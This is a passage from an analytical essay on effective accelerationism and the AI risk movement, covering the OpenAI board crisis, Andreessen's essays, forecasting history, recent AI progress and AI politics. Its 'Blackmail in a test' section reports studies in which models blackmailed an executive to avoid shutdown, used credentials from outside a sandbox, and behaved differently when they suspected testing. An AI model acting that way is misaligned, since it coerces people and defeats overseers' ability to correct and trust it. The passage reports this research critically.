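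But honesty and safety are hard to separate here, because a board that exists to keep a dangerous technology under control has a special reason to care whether the chief executive tells it the truth. One section of the memo concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through the company's safety review board, and what Altman had told Murati about this. According to Republic World, Sutskever said in court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* points out that the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's charitable purpose and seem to have worried that they could no longer supervise Altman.

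The testimony supports a weaker version of e/acc's story. Toner was readier than Sutskever to let OpenAI fail or to hand it to Anthropic, probably because of her view of the mission, which many people in AI safety would share. But the effective altruists on the board did not start the effort to remove Altman, and the evidence that persuaded them came from his own senior colleagues. An ordinary company might well have had the same quarrel, but OpenAI's directors had no investors to answer to and could consider closing the company an acceptable result.

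Altman's return was at most a partial victory for e/acc's followers. A later list of directors in OpenAI's *Our structure* still includes D'Angelo, as well as Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center.

### One movement or many

The records of 2023 offer e/acc's followers real evidence for the view that they face a coordinated network. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute and then gave money alongside it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supported the Center for AI Safety. He also personally gave $1 million to the research group of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and supported several teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism through Lightspeed Grants. People also moved between grantmakers, charities and companies, and some married one another.

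Émile Torres, who dislikes e/acc, also sees it and AI safety as one movement. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) argues that researchers such as Yudkowsky took up AI safety because they wanted superintelligence to deliver a posthuman utopia. Torres notes that under Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, permanently giving up the technology needed for that utopia would count as a catastrophe. On this account, AI safety researchers and accelerationists want similar futures and disagree about how to get there, which fits their common origin among the Extropians. The account describes the founders better than the people who joined later, many of whom just want to avoid being killed by AI.

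People in AI safety answer that they agree on very little. The pause letter divided them within days. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that humanity had to "shut it all down". *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments* supported the letter but said that if a few laboratories had paused alone, the effect would probably have been bad. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees "disagree profoundly" about how likely catastrophes are and how to prevent them. He cited two papers by grantees as an example. One found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and the other found that current models did not increase the risk.

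The donors also disagree. In March 2026 Buterin distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute's lobbying and warned against centralized approaches to AI safety. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports that he said his gift did not make him a party to the institute's policies.

Much work on AI safety also happens outside this circle. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes, a problem that would interest engineers with no connection to effective altruism. But the review searched for any paper on "robust" machine learning and left out forums such as LessWrong, where the movement does much of its arguing. It is good evidence that "AI safety" covers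 more than the AI risk movement, but it doesn't show much about how united that movement is.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process suggests how people can share funding without agreeing on a program. Each of its six advisers estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. An algorithm then let the advisers take turns assigning money according to their own estimates, and they discussed and revised the results. The fund says this favors projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Organizations with opposite views could therefore both be funded without having to persuade each other.

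The movement's deepest disagreement is about whether to build the technology at all. Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement and leads Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable AI in the world. Anthropic's defenders think it is better for cautious people to be at the frontier than to leave it to others, while campaigners for a pause think this only adds another competitor to the race. Anthropic has done so much to accelerate AI that it is hard to count it among the decels.

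The grants support the same conclusion. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for the second half of 2023, the three grants whose names mention a pause or a moratorium came to $138,900, less than 1% of the total. Tallinn funded all three through Lightspeed Grants. Another $600,000 went to the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, so some of the money did pay for political influence. Most of the rest went to research and training, including work on making AI systems more reliable, which Bayeslord says e/acc supports.

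## Marc Andreessen's two essays of 2023 and the enemies they name

On June 6, 2023, a week after the extinction statement, Marc Andreessen answered people who feared AI with *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which argued that AI would not destroy the world and that people had a moral obligation to develop it. In October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), a longer list of beliefs about growth, markets and machines. The two essays brought e/acc's themes to people who had never heard of Beff Jezos. *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, noted with some alarm that he had 1.2 million Twitter followers.

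Andreessen wrote his June 2023 essay mainly against the AI risk movement. In his October essay, he listed a dozen ideas as the enemy, and existential risk was only one of them.

### From Netscape to AI investing

Andreessen made his name in the 1990s boom. As a student he led the team that built Mosaic, the first easy-to-use graphical web browser that ran on many kinds of computers, and he then co-founded the browser company Netscape (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He and Ben Horowitz now run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. It invests in young technology companies, many of which develop AI.

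In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen recalled that outsiders dismissed the technology industry's work as trivial for the first fifteen or twenty years of his career, then began calling it evil over the following decade. He thought that both charges were wrong, but that people in the industry had a responsibility to explain themselves. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports that Andreessen wrote the June essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington.

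### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen borrowed an idea that economists use to explain why reforms go wrong. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made fortunes because the ban removed their legal competitors.

In his version, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe that it threatens humanity. The Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few large AI companies and shut out start-ups and developers of open-source models, which anyone can use and modify. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but by 2023 the same banks were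 much larger.

Andreessen thinks the Baptists give the Bootleggers cover even when the Baptists are right. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous could therefore accept his whole argument and look for rules that large companies would dislike. The pause letter arguably proposed such a rule. It asked laboratories to stop at the level of GPT-4, which would have kept OpenAI from advancing while its competitors caught up. Andreessen's argument fits licensing better, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up can't.

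Andreessen then reclassified many of the Baptists as probable Bootleggers, writing that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" probably is one. In making this charge, he linked to pages from Stanford University and the Brookings Institution, among others. In notes on a copy of the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs objected that the Stanford researchers had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

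Grant records show that the AI risk movement paid people to study catastrophes. But grants to individuals were modest on average, and many of the movement's researchers could have worked for an AI company, which offered a better chance of getting rich than warning about AI did.

Andreessen himself has a financial interest in opposing AI regulation, as a brewer had in opposing Prohibition. He closed the June essay by saying that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they could. In an interview transcribed on Versolexis' *Marc Andreessen*, the host says that the firm manages more than $90 billion. Rules that made it expensive to start an AI company would reduce the value of its investments. By the test he applied to safety researchers, readers should discount what he says too. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, though, and he conceded that it is not enough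 to question people's motives.

### The charge that AI risk is a cult

Andreessen questioned the motives of people who build AI and also warn about it. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, who said of Robert Oppenheimer's regrets about the atomic bomb that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin". Andreessen thought AI researchers were likewise advertising the importance of their work.

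He also called AI risk a cult and compared it with other cults in California, some of them deadly. He took Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming transformation will change everything, and applied it to AI risk. In his version, believers expect an AI apocalypse, think that only bans or airstrikes can prevent it, and look forward to a purified world in which everyone admits the believers were right.

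Some of this definition fits Andreessen's own essay. He expected AI to help people cure all diseases and travel between the stars, and he wrote that if machines replaced all human labor, the result would be "a material utopia". The part about airstrikes applies only to his opponents, and to few of them. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban on training powerful AI. The pause letter contained no such proposal. A group that resembles a cult can still be right about a danger, so the comparison is a poor substitute for evidence about AI.

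Some of the sharpest replies came from other investors. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, on the blog of the venture capital firm Point Nine, criticized the essay as "riddled with ad hominem arguments". *Why AI may not save the world* came from a private equity investor who was "MASSIVELY bullish on AI" but found Andreessen's treatment of the risks too simple. Neither critic fits his scheme very well, because both had reasons to want a boom and nobody was paying them to spread panic.

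### Whether a machine has to want anything

Andreessen's main argument against the fear that AI will cause human extinction is that it rests on a category error, because it credits AI with goals that only living things can have. Animals fight to survive because they evolved to, he argues, but AI didn't evolve. It is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". Since it isn't alive, he reasons, it has no goals and can't want to kill anyone.

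A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen that February, published a reply, *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He called it "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build, and thought a programmer like Andreessen should know that. The Chernobyl reactor melted down even though it had no goals and its engineers did not want it to.

This reply works because the danger doesn't depend on whether a machine is alive. A chess program doesn't want things the way a person does, but it reliably captures an undefended queen. AI risk researchers worry about a system that pursues a badly chosen objective just as competently outside a game. Such a system might resist being switched off simply because it couldn't finish its task afterwards.

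A defender of Andreessen could answer that the Chernobyl comparison assumes too much. Physicists knew before the accident how a chain reaction could run out of control, whereas in 2023 nobody could show a language model doing anything comparable. Andreessen made a similar point when he asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were getting into a danger zone. These are good questions, and the best part of his case. They also had partial answers, since a team at the Alignment Research Center was already testing models for dangerous abilities. But Andreessen did not apply the same standard to his own forecast that AI will never have goals, because he gave no test that would show it was wrong.

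As Jacobs noticed, Andreessen's description of AI also changes during the essay. Early on, he promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely compassionate" and offers "the machine version of infinite love". A few pages later, he compares AI to a toaster. He could reasonably reply that a program can act compassionately without feeling anything, but the same would be true of acting ruthlessly, so fearing a ruthless AI would not be the category error he says it is.

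a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarizes a conversation about AI that writes software on its own and helps to improve itself. Andreessen's earlier comparison of AI to a toaster fits such systems poorly. He makes a better argument in this conversation, which is that utopians and doomers both expect change too soon, because the world is messy and its eight billion people adapt slowly. If he is right, people will have time to notice mistakes and correct them, but the rapid boom he promised in 2023 is also less likely.

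Andreessen's argument that AI, like a toaster, is a tool with no aims of its own also separates him from e/acc's founders. Verdon and Bayeslord thought that intelligence might outgrow the human form and that people should not mind, but a mere tool can hardly be humanity's successor. Andreessen was closer to the founders in how he described their opponents. He wrote of "hall monitors", as Verdon did, and warned that only a world government that watched every computer could stop AI from spreading, much like the panopticon Bayeslord had described.

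### The other risks in the June essay

Andreessen also denied that AI would cause mass unemployment or crippling inequality, and argued that it would lower prices, raise wages and create new kinds of work. He agreed that criminals and terrorists would use it, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI were the right response.

Andreessen answered the fear that AI would ruin society by attacking a second opponent, the people who want to stop models from producing hate speech and misinformation. He compared them with the "trust and safety" staff who decide what users may post on social media. He knew the disputes over such decisions well as a director of Facebook's parent company. Fortune (2023) built its report around his warning about the "thought police". Andreessen said this second group used the term "AI alignment", while those who feared extinction said "AI safety". This is misleading,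 because the researchers who feared extinction had long used "alignment" for their own work.

Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would develop the most powerful AI first. He wanted American companies, scientists and the government to work "in concert" until American and Western AI dominated the world, even inside China. Technology optimists in the 1990s had mostly asked governments to keep out of the way, as Barlow did when he told them to leave cyberspace alone. Andreessen still opposed regulation, but he gave the state a much larger role in technology's success.

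### Twelve names for one campaign

The October manifesto has a section called "The Enemy". Andreessen says there that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, a gentler line than he took in June. He then describes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life that has lasted six decades, and gives twelve names for it:

- existential risk
- sustainability
- ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies
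- the Sustainable Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted in 2015
- social responsibility
- stakeholder capitalism, the idea that companies should serve workers and communities as well as shareholders
- the Precautionary Principle, which calls for restraint when a new technology might cause serious harm
- trust and safety
- tech ethics
- risk management
- de-growth, the idea that rich countries should shrink their economies
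- the limits of growth

Andreessen also lists stagnation, bureaucracy, monopolies, socialism, universities and several others as enemies. He does not name effective altruism or AI safety anywhere in the manifesto.

Existential risk comes first among the twelve, but Andreessen dates the campaign to six decades before 2023, or 1963, and Bostrom published his definition of the term in 2002. By that dating, the AI risk movement joined a campaign that was already about forty years old. Andreessen's account also fits poorly with his memories of Netscape, when critics thought his work was trivial and the campaign, supposedly running since the 1960s, did not target him. He may have had nuclear power in mind, since he says that activists invented the Precautionary Principle to stop it and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime.

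Journalists noticed how broad the list of enemies was. VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto* named ESG and trust and safety in its headline. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that naming enemies weakened an otherwise strong argument. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected Andreessen's claim that techno-optimism was neither. But James Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, found nothing to disagree with.

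Andreessen's list of enemies weakens the case that opposition to the AI risk movement is what makes e/acc new. Max More attacked "apocalyptic environmentalism" in 1996, and his institute was fighting advocates of precaution in 2004. Postrel's stasists of 1998 were as mixed a group as Andreessen's enemies and also had no common organization. Andreessen's harshest line about AI, that preventable deaths caused by slowing it down are "a form of murder," also has a precedent. In 2001 an Extropian accused opponents of technology of having "the blood of billions" on their hands.

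Andreessen could treat existential risk as part of the older enemy only by leaving out his answer to it. He answers the other eleven enemies on his list by arguing that growth makes people richer, that richer societies clean up their environment and that new technology solves the problems of the old. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". These arguments don't address the fear that AI might kill everybody. The manifesto's only response to that fear is a stated belief in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse". He had made his arguments about toasters, cults and falsifiable hypotheses in his June essay, where he answered the AI risk movement directly and could reuse little from the optimism of the 1990s.

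Andreessen also had business reasons to define the enemy so broadly. His firm, a16z, invests across the technology industry, so it has to deal with ESG standards, content rules and financial regulators as well as AI safety. The firm's later writing keeps this broad definition. Danco (2025), in *Builders, Solvers and Cynics*, discusses "reactionary anti-tech sentiment" in general, and a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* describes the firm's political program as a defense of "builders" against entrenched interests. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), Andreessen says that regulation, policy choices and a lack of infrastructure are among the biggest barriers to progress.

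### The patron saints

Andreessen ended the manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work he recommended in place of notes. Gary Marcus, in *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, remarked that he cited 56 allies "and nobody who disagrees". The first two are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, the Twitter accounts of e/acc's founders. The list is alphabetical by first name, and "@" sorts before "A", so their position need not be a mark of honor.

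At least six of the others were prominent in the technology optimism of the 1990s. They include Kevin Kelly, George Gilder, Virginia Postrel, Ray Kurzweil, *Wired* co-founder Louis Rossetto, and Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* had brought the hippie counterculture and computing together. The list also includes free-market economists such as Hayek, the accelerationist Nick Land, and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand, but not Max More. Another name on it is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto. Andreessen reworked a passage from Marinetti's manifesto of 1909, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

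The names support the critics who read the manifesto as a revival of the Californian ideology, and they also show which parts of e/acc Andreessen kept. He says he believes in "accelerationism", in "embracing variance" and in the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credits to Land. He wants to multiply everyone's energy use by a thousand. But he doesn't mention entropy, and neither Jeremy England nor Ilya Prigogine is among the saints. He wants more energy because it would make goods cheap and allow the planet to support 50 billion people or more. He also writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us", which Verdon and Bayeslord's physics could not guarantee.

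## Deep learning's progress as a reason for optimism and for alarm

In the 1990s, nobody could demonstrate an AI that did most of what people can do, but forecasters expected one, mainly because computers kept getting faster. E/acc appeared when deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on huge numbers of examples, was already producing useful systems. This working technology may distinguish the movement from its predecessors, and it may also explain why the movement's opponents became prominent at about the same time.

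### What forecasters could show in the 1990s

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge 1993). The Extropians took the word "singularity" from him. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

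His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. He could also point to programs that did algebra, helped engineers with design and played chess better than almost all humans. He expected the software to be difficult, with "lots of false starts". He also described how he might be wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, which could mean that the computers of 1992 were ten billion times less powerful than a human brain. If so, he thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever "wake up".

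Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion. Moravec expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach this speed in the 2020s.

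By his measure, a robot vehicle that could follow roads had the mental power of a housefly. He could also point to dictation software, programs that read printed text, and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. He noticed that the newer programs learned most of their content from examples, and that once one machine had learned something, others could copy it. He described well where AI was going, but he underestimated how much people would spend on it. He doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. AI companies now spend far more than that to train a single model.

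Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power between 2020 and 2025, and most people to have neural implants in the 2020s. He estimated the brain's speed by counting connections between neurons instead of scaling up from the retina as Moravec did. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he put it at 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and noted that a specialized neural computer of the time was 150 million times too slow.

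The two men still named nearly the same decade, because a 200-fold difference takes only about eight years to make up if computers double in speed every year, as Moravec thought they were doing. This made the forecasts robust to errors about the brain but almost entirely dependent on the hardware trend. A reader in 1999 could accept the trend and still doubt that anyone would know what to do with the hardware. Kurzweil's answer was that researchers would reverse engineer the brain, which he expected by 2029, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. The language models of the 2020s instead came from training on enormous amounts of text, which didn't require anyone to understand the brain first.

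### The internet also worked

The optimists of the 1990s also had a working technology, the internet. Andreessen had helped to build it, millions of people used it, and it made *Wired*'s enthusiasm believable. Anyone who calls e/acc new because its technology works has to explain why the internet doesn't count as a working technology.

Vinge thought large networks and their users might together become a superhuman intelligence, and that progress on the internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He wrote, correctly, that the internet's power was "vastly underestimated".

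But the internet could succeed completely without showing whether machines would ever think. It let people publish, trade and argue with each other, and its critics worried about monopolies, lost jobs and government power. AI, the technology that might replace humanity, was separate and could barely follow a road. An optimist could therefore defend the internet with evidence and talk about superhuman AI as a distant hope, and few people would ask whether the internet might lead to disaster through AI.

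Deep learning removed this separation. The systems that answer customers' questions and write their software are early versions of what Vinge was forecasting, so each improvement in the product is also evidence about the forecast. The objection refutes the claim that earlier optimists had nothing to show, but e/acc's situation is still different because its followers use the technology its opponents fear every day.

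### How far the technology has come

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper of the same name and reported that the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat. The exam's designers had removed questions that the models of the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low, and Fable 5.2 had access to tools. Even so, the exam had a successor within two years, though its name suggested it might be the last one needed. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced it in its main index with a refined version with 1,000 questions.

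Mathematics provides more striking evidence, because a proof is either valid or not. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

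Few people had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Forecasters in the 1990s had expected more than the technology would deliver for many years, but this time it advanced faster than even people who followed it closely had expected.

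Deep learning's progress is still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on groups of four closely related tasks. Most wrong answers involved pictures.

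### One proof and two lessons

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. In *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on AI risk, Nick Bostrom had already imagined an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing material to do it.

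An accelerationist could fairly point out that Alpöge and Claude proved it without converting the solar system into computing hardware. But Bostrom's story was about a machine far more capable than its makers that nobody could restrain. The proof doesn't test that case, though it does bring such a machine closer.

Williams also considers a less dramatic reading, in which the ability to solve hard mathematical problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI might prove the deepest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Kelly and colleagues' results give this reading some support. Such a limit would relieve people who fear extinction, but it would disappoint e/acc's followers just as much, since an AI that can't plan a wedding is unlikely to end poverty or run a space program. Both sides' predictions depend on AI's abilities being general, so both treat a mathematical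 result like this one as confirmation.

The same holds for products. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the new models cost 20% less to use than the previous ones and set records on several benchmarks. Anthropic says the models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. Unlike Max More, who could offer his readers principles and a magazine, an accelerationist can tell a skeptic to try the technology the same day.

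Fable and Mythos are the same model under two names. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, and makes organizations apply for Mythos. It does this because the knowledge that helps someone develop a medicine or repair software can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The safeguards therefore become more important as the model becomes more useful.

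### A common cause

Deep learning's progress might therefore have produced both e/acc and the AI risk movement as the public knows it. If so, both were mostly reacting to the same technology, even though they would look like rivals that created each other.

The dates support part of this. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar, e/acc reached a wide audience and the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement. In May of that year, Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He changed his mind because of what the models could do, not because of e/acc. Similarly, most people who were excited by ChatGPT had probably never heard of effective altruism.

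But progress in deep learning can't explain how the AI risk movement began. Yudkowsky's institute turned to the dangers of AI around 2005, when neural networks could do very little. Forecasts were enough to alarm some people, and future optimists were reading the same ones. In 1993 Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, and admitted that for all his "rampant technological optimism" he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. In March 1998 Bostrom sent the abstract of Moravec's paper to the Extropians' mailing list (*ANNOUNCEMENT*, Bostrom 1998). *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

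ChatGPT's release also doesn't explain why e/acc's founders chose to oppose the AI risk movement, since they had done so months earlier. Deep learning's progress explains well the size of both movements and the attention they got. It explains their quarrel less well, because two groups could have watched the same progress without opposing each other.

### Blackmail in a test

Better AI has also made some of e/acc's claims easier to test. Andreessen claims that fear of AI is a category error because a machine has no goals. That was hard to test on the chatbots of early 2023, which mostly answered one question at a time, but companies now give models long tasks and access to email, files and other software.

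In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not end it.

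The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen in an office. A defender of Andreessen could add that the models were imitating the many stories they had read about threatened machines. That may well be true, but a model imitating a blackmailer can still send a real threat if it has an email account. AI models never evolved to fight for survival, as Andreessen had pointed out, but these models acted as if they had. The result also weakens Verdon's reassurance in 2026 that AI has little interest in its own survival.

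Accelerationists reasonably reply that the harm AI has done remains small beside its benefits, and that engineers correct faults as they find them. Anthropic's own tests offer some support. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes trials in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%.

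But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. When Lynch and colleagues earlier asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it decided that it was, and in 6.5% of those in which it decided that it was in a test. Some of the improvement in Mythos 5.2 could therefore come from a better ability to recognize tests, though nobody can tell how much from the percentages alone.

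Andreessen's case for AI relies heavily on diseases that it has yet to cure. If a comparison of harms with benefits counts those future cures, it also has to count future catastrophes. The small amount of harm so far is weak evidence about systems much more capable than today's.

### Whether rival AIs would contain each other

Accelerationists who accept that one AI might become dangerous often expect other AIs to stop it. This requires several systems of similar ability, and several existed in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50.

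However, Anthropic and OpenAI made all of the top five models between them. The gap between the leader and the best open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, had grown from 3 points to 12. Verdon wants power over AI to be widely spread, but by this measure it was becoming more concentrated, while the technology advanced as fast as he could have hoped.

Rival AIs also need to fail in different ways to check each other. Lynch and colleagues found blackmail in models from competing companies, which train them by similar methods on much of the same text. Two AIs with the same fault might misbehave in the same situation, so one would be a poor guard against the other.

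Vinge had a more basic objection to relying on competition. He argued in 1993 that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous version. Fable 5.2 is a partial counterexample, since it has strong safeguards and still set records. But its safeguards restrict what customers can ask for in a few fields and put Anthropic at little disadvantage elsewhere, while Vinge was thinking of limits on everything the machine could do. He also doubted that laws would help, because a country that banned such machines would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". Accelerationists now say nearly the same thing to argue for going faster, but Vinge, who thought the machines might kill everyone, was explaining why he doubted that anyone could stop.

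## The conflict in American politics, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the argument over whether to slow AI down moved from Twitter to the California legislature. It then reached a presidential campaign, the Pentagon and the congressional elections of November 2026. Some of e/acc's best-known supporters spent millions of dollars on the dispute. But many of their allies never used the label and had ordinary business reasons to oppose regulation, so it is hard to tell how much e/acc contributed.

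### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that hardly any model had reached. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, for instance from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage, for instance from a cyberattack on the power grid. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules, but nobody would have needed a license to release a model.

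The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The AI risk movement, which had asked for a voluntary pause in 2023, had now helped to draft legislation.

The opponents included Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google, OpenAI, and Garry Tan's Y Combinator. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Andreessen and Tan had both used the e/acc label, but Pelosi and Google had no connection with the movement. OpenAI argued that rules of this kind should come from the federal government.

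Many opponents said the bill would crush start-ups, a weak objection because a typical start-up couldn't spend $100 million training one model. Their objection about open models was stronger. A developer that gives a model away can't supervise how others use it, and might stop releasing open models to avoid the legal risk. Wiener amended the bill so that anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would be responsible for the new version. After these and other changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

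Both houses passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. His objection differed from that of investors, who had complained that the bill would burden small developers.

The opponents delayed regulation by only a year. On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but not to hire auditors.

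### Why investors backed Trump

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced in July 2024 that they would support Donald Trump for president. They disliked President Biden's cryptocurrency policies and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. They also objected to his 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. The Republican platform promised to repeal the order.

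Andreessen later said that Biden officials had told him the government would work closely with two or three large AI companies and that he shouldn't bother funding start-ups. If he reported the meeting accurately, the officials were planning almost exactly what he had warned about in 2023 with his story of Baptists and Bootleggers. Even if he exaggerated, his account suggests that he feared for his investments as well as for progress.

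Elon Musk also endorsed Trump that July and became his largest donor. But Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, and he supported SB 1047 in August 2024. A technologist's support for Trump therefore did not reliably indicate their views on AI risk.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Congress was less helpful to the investors. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The next month, some of the investors started a group to influence who was elected to Congress.

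### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

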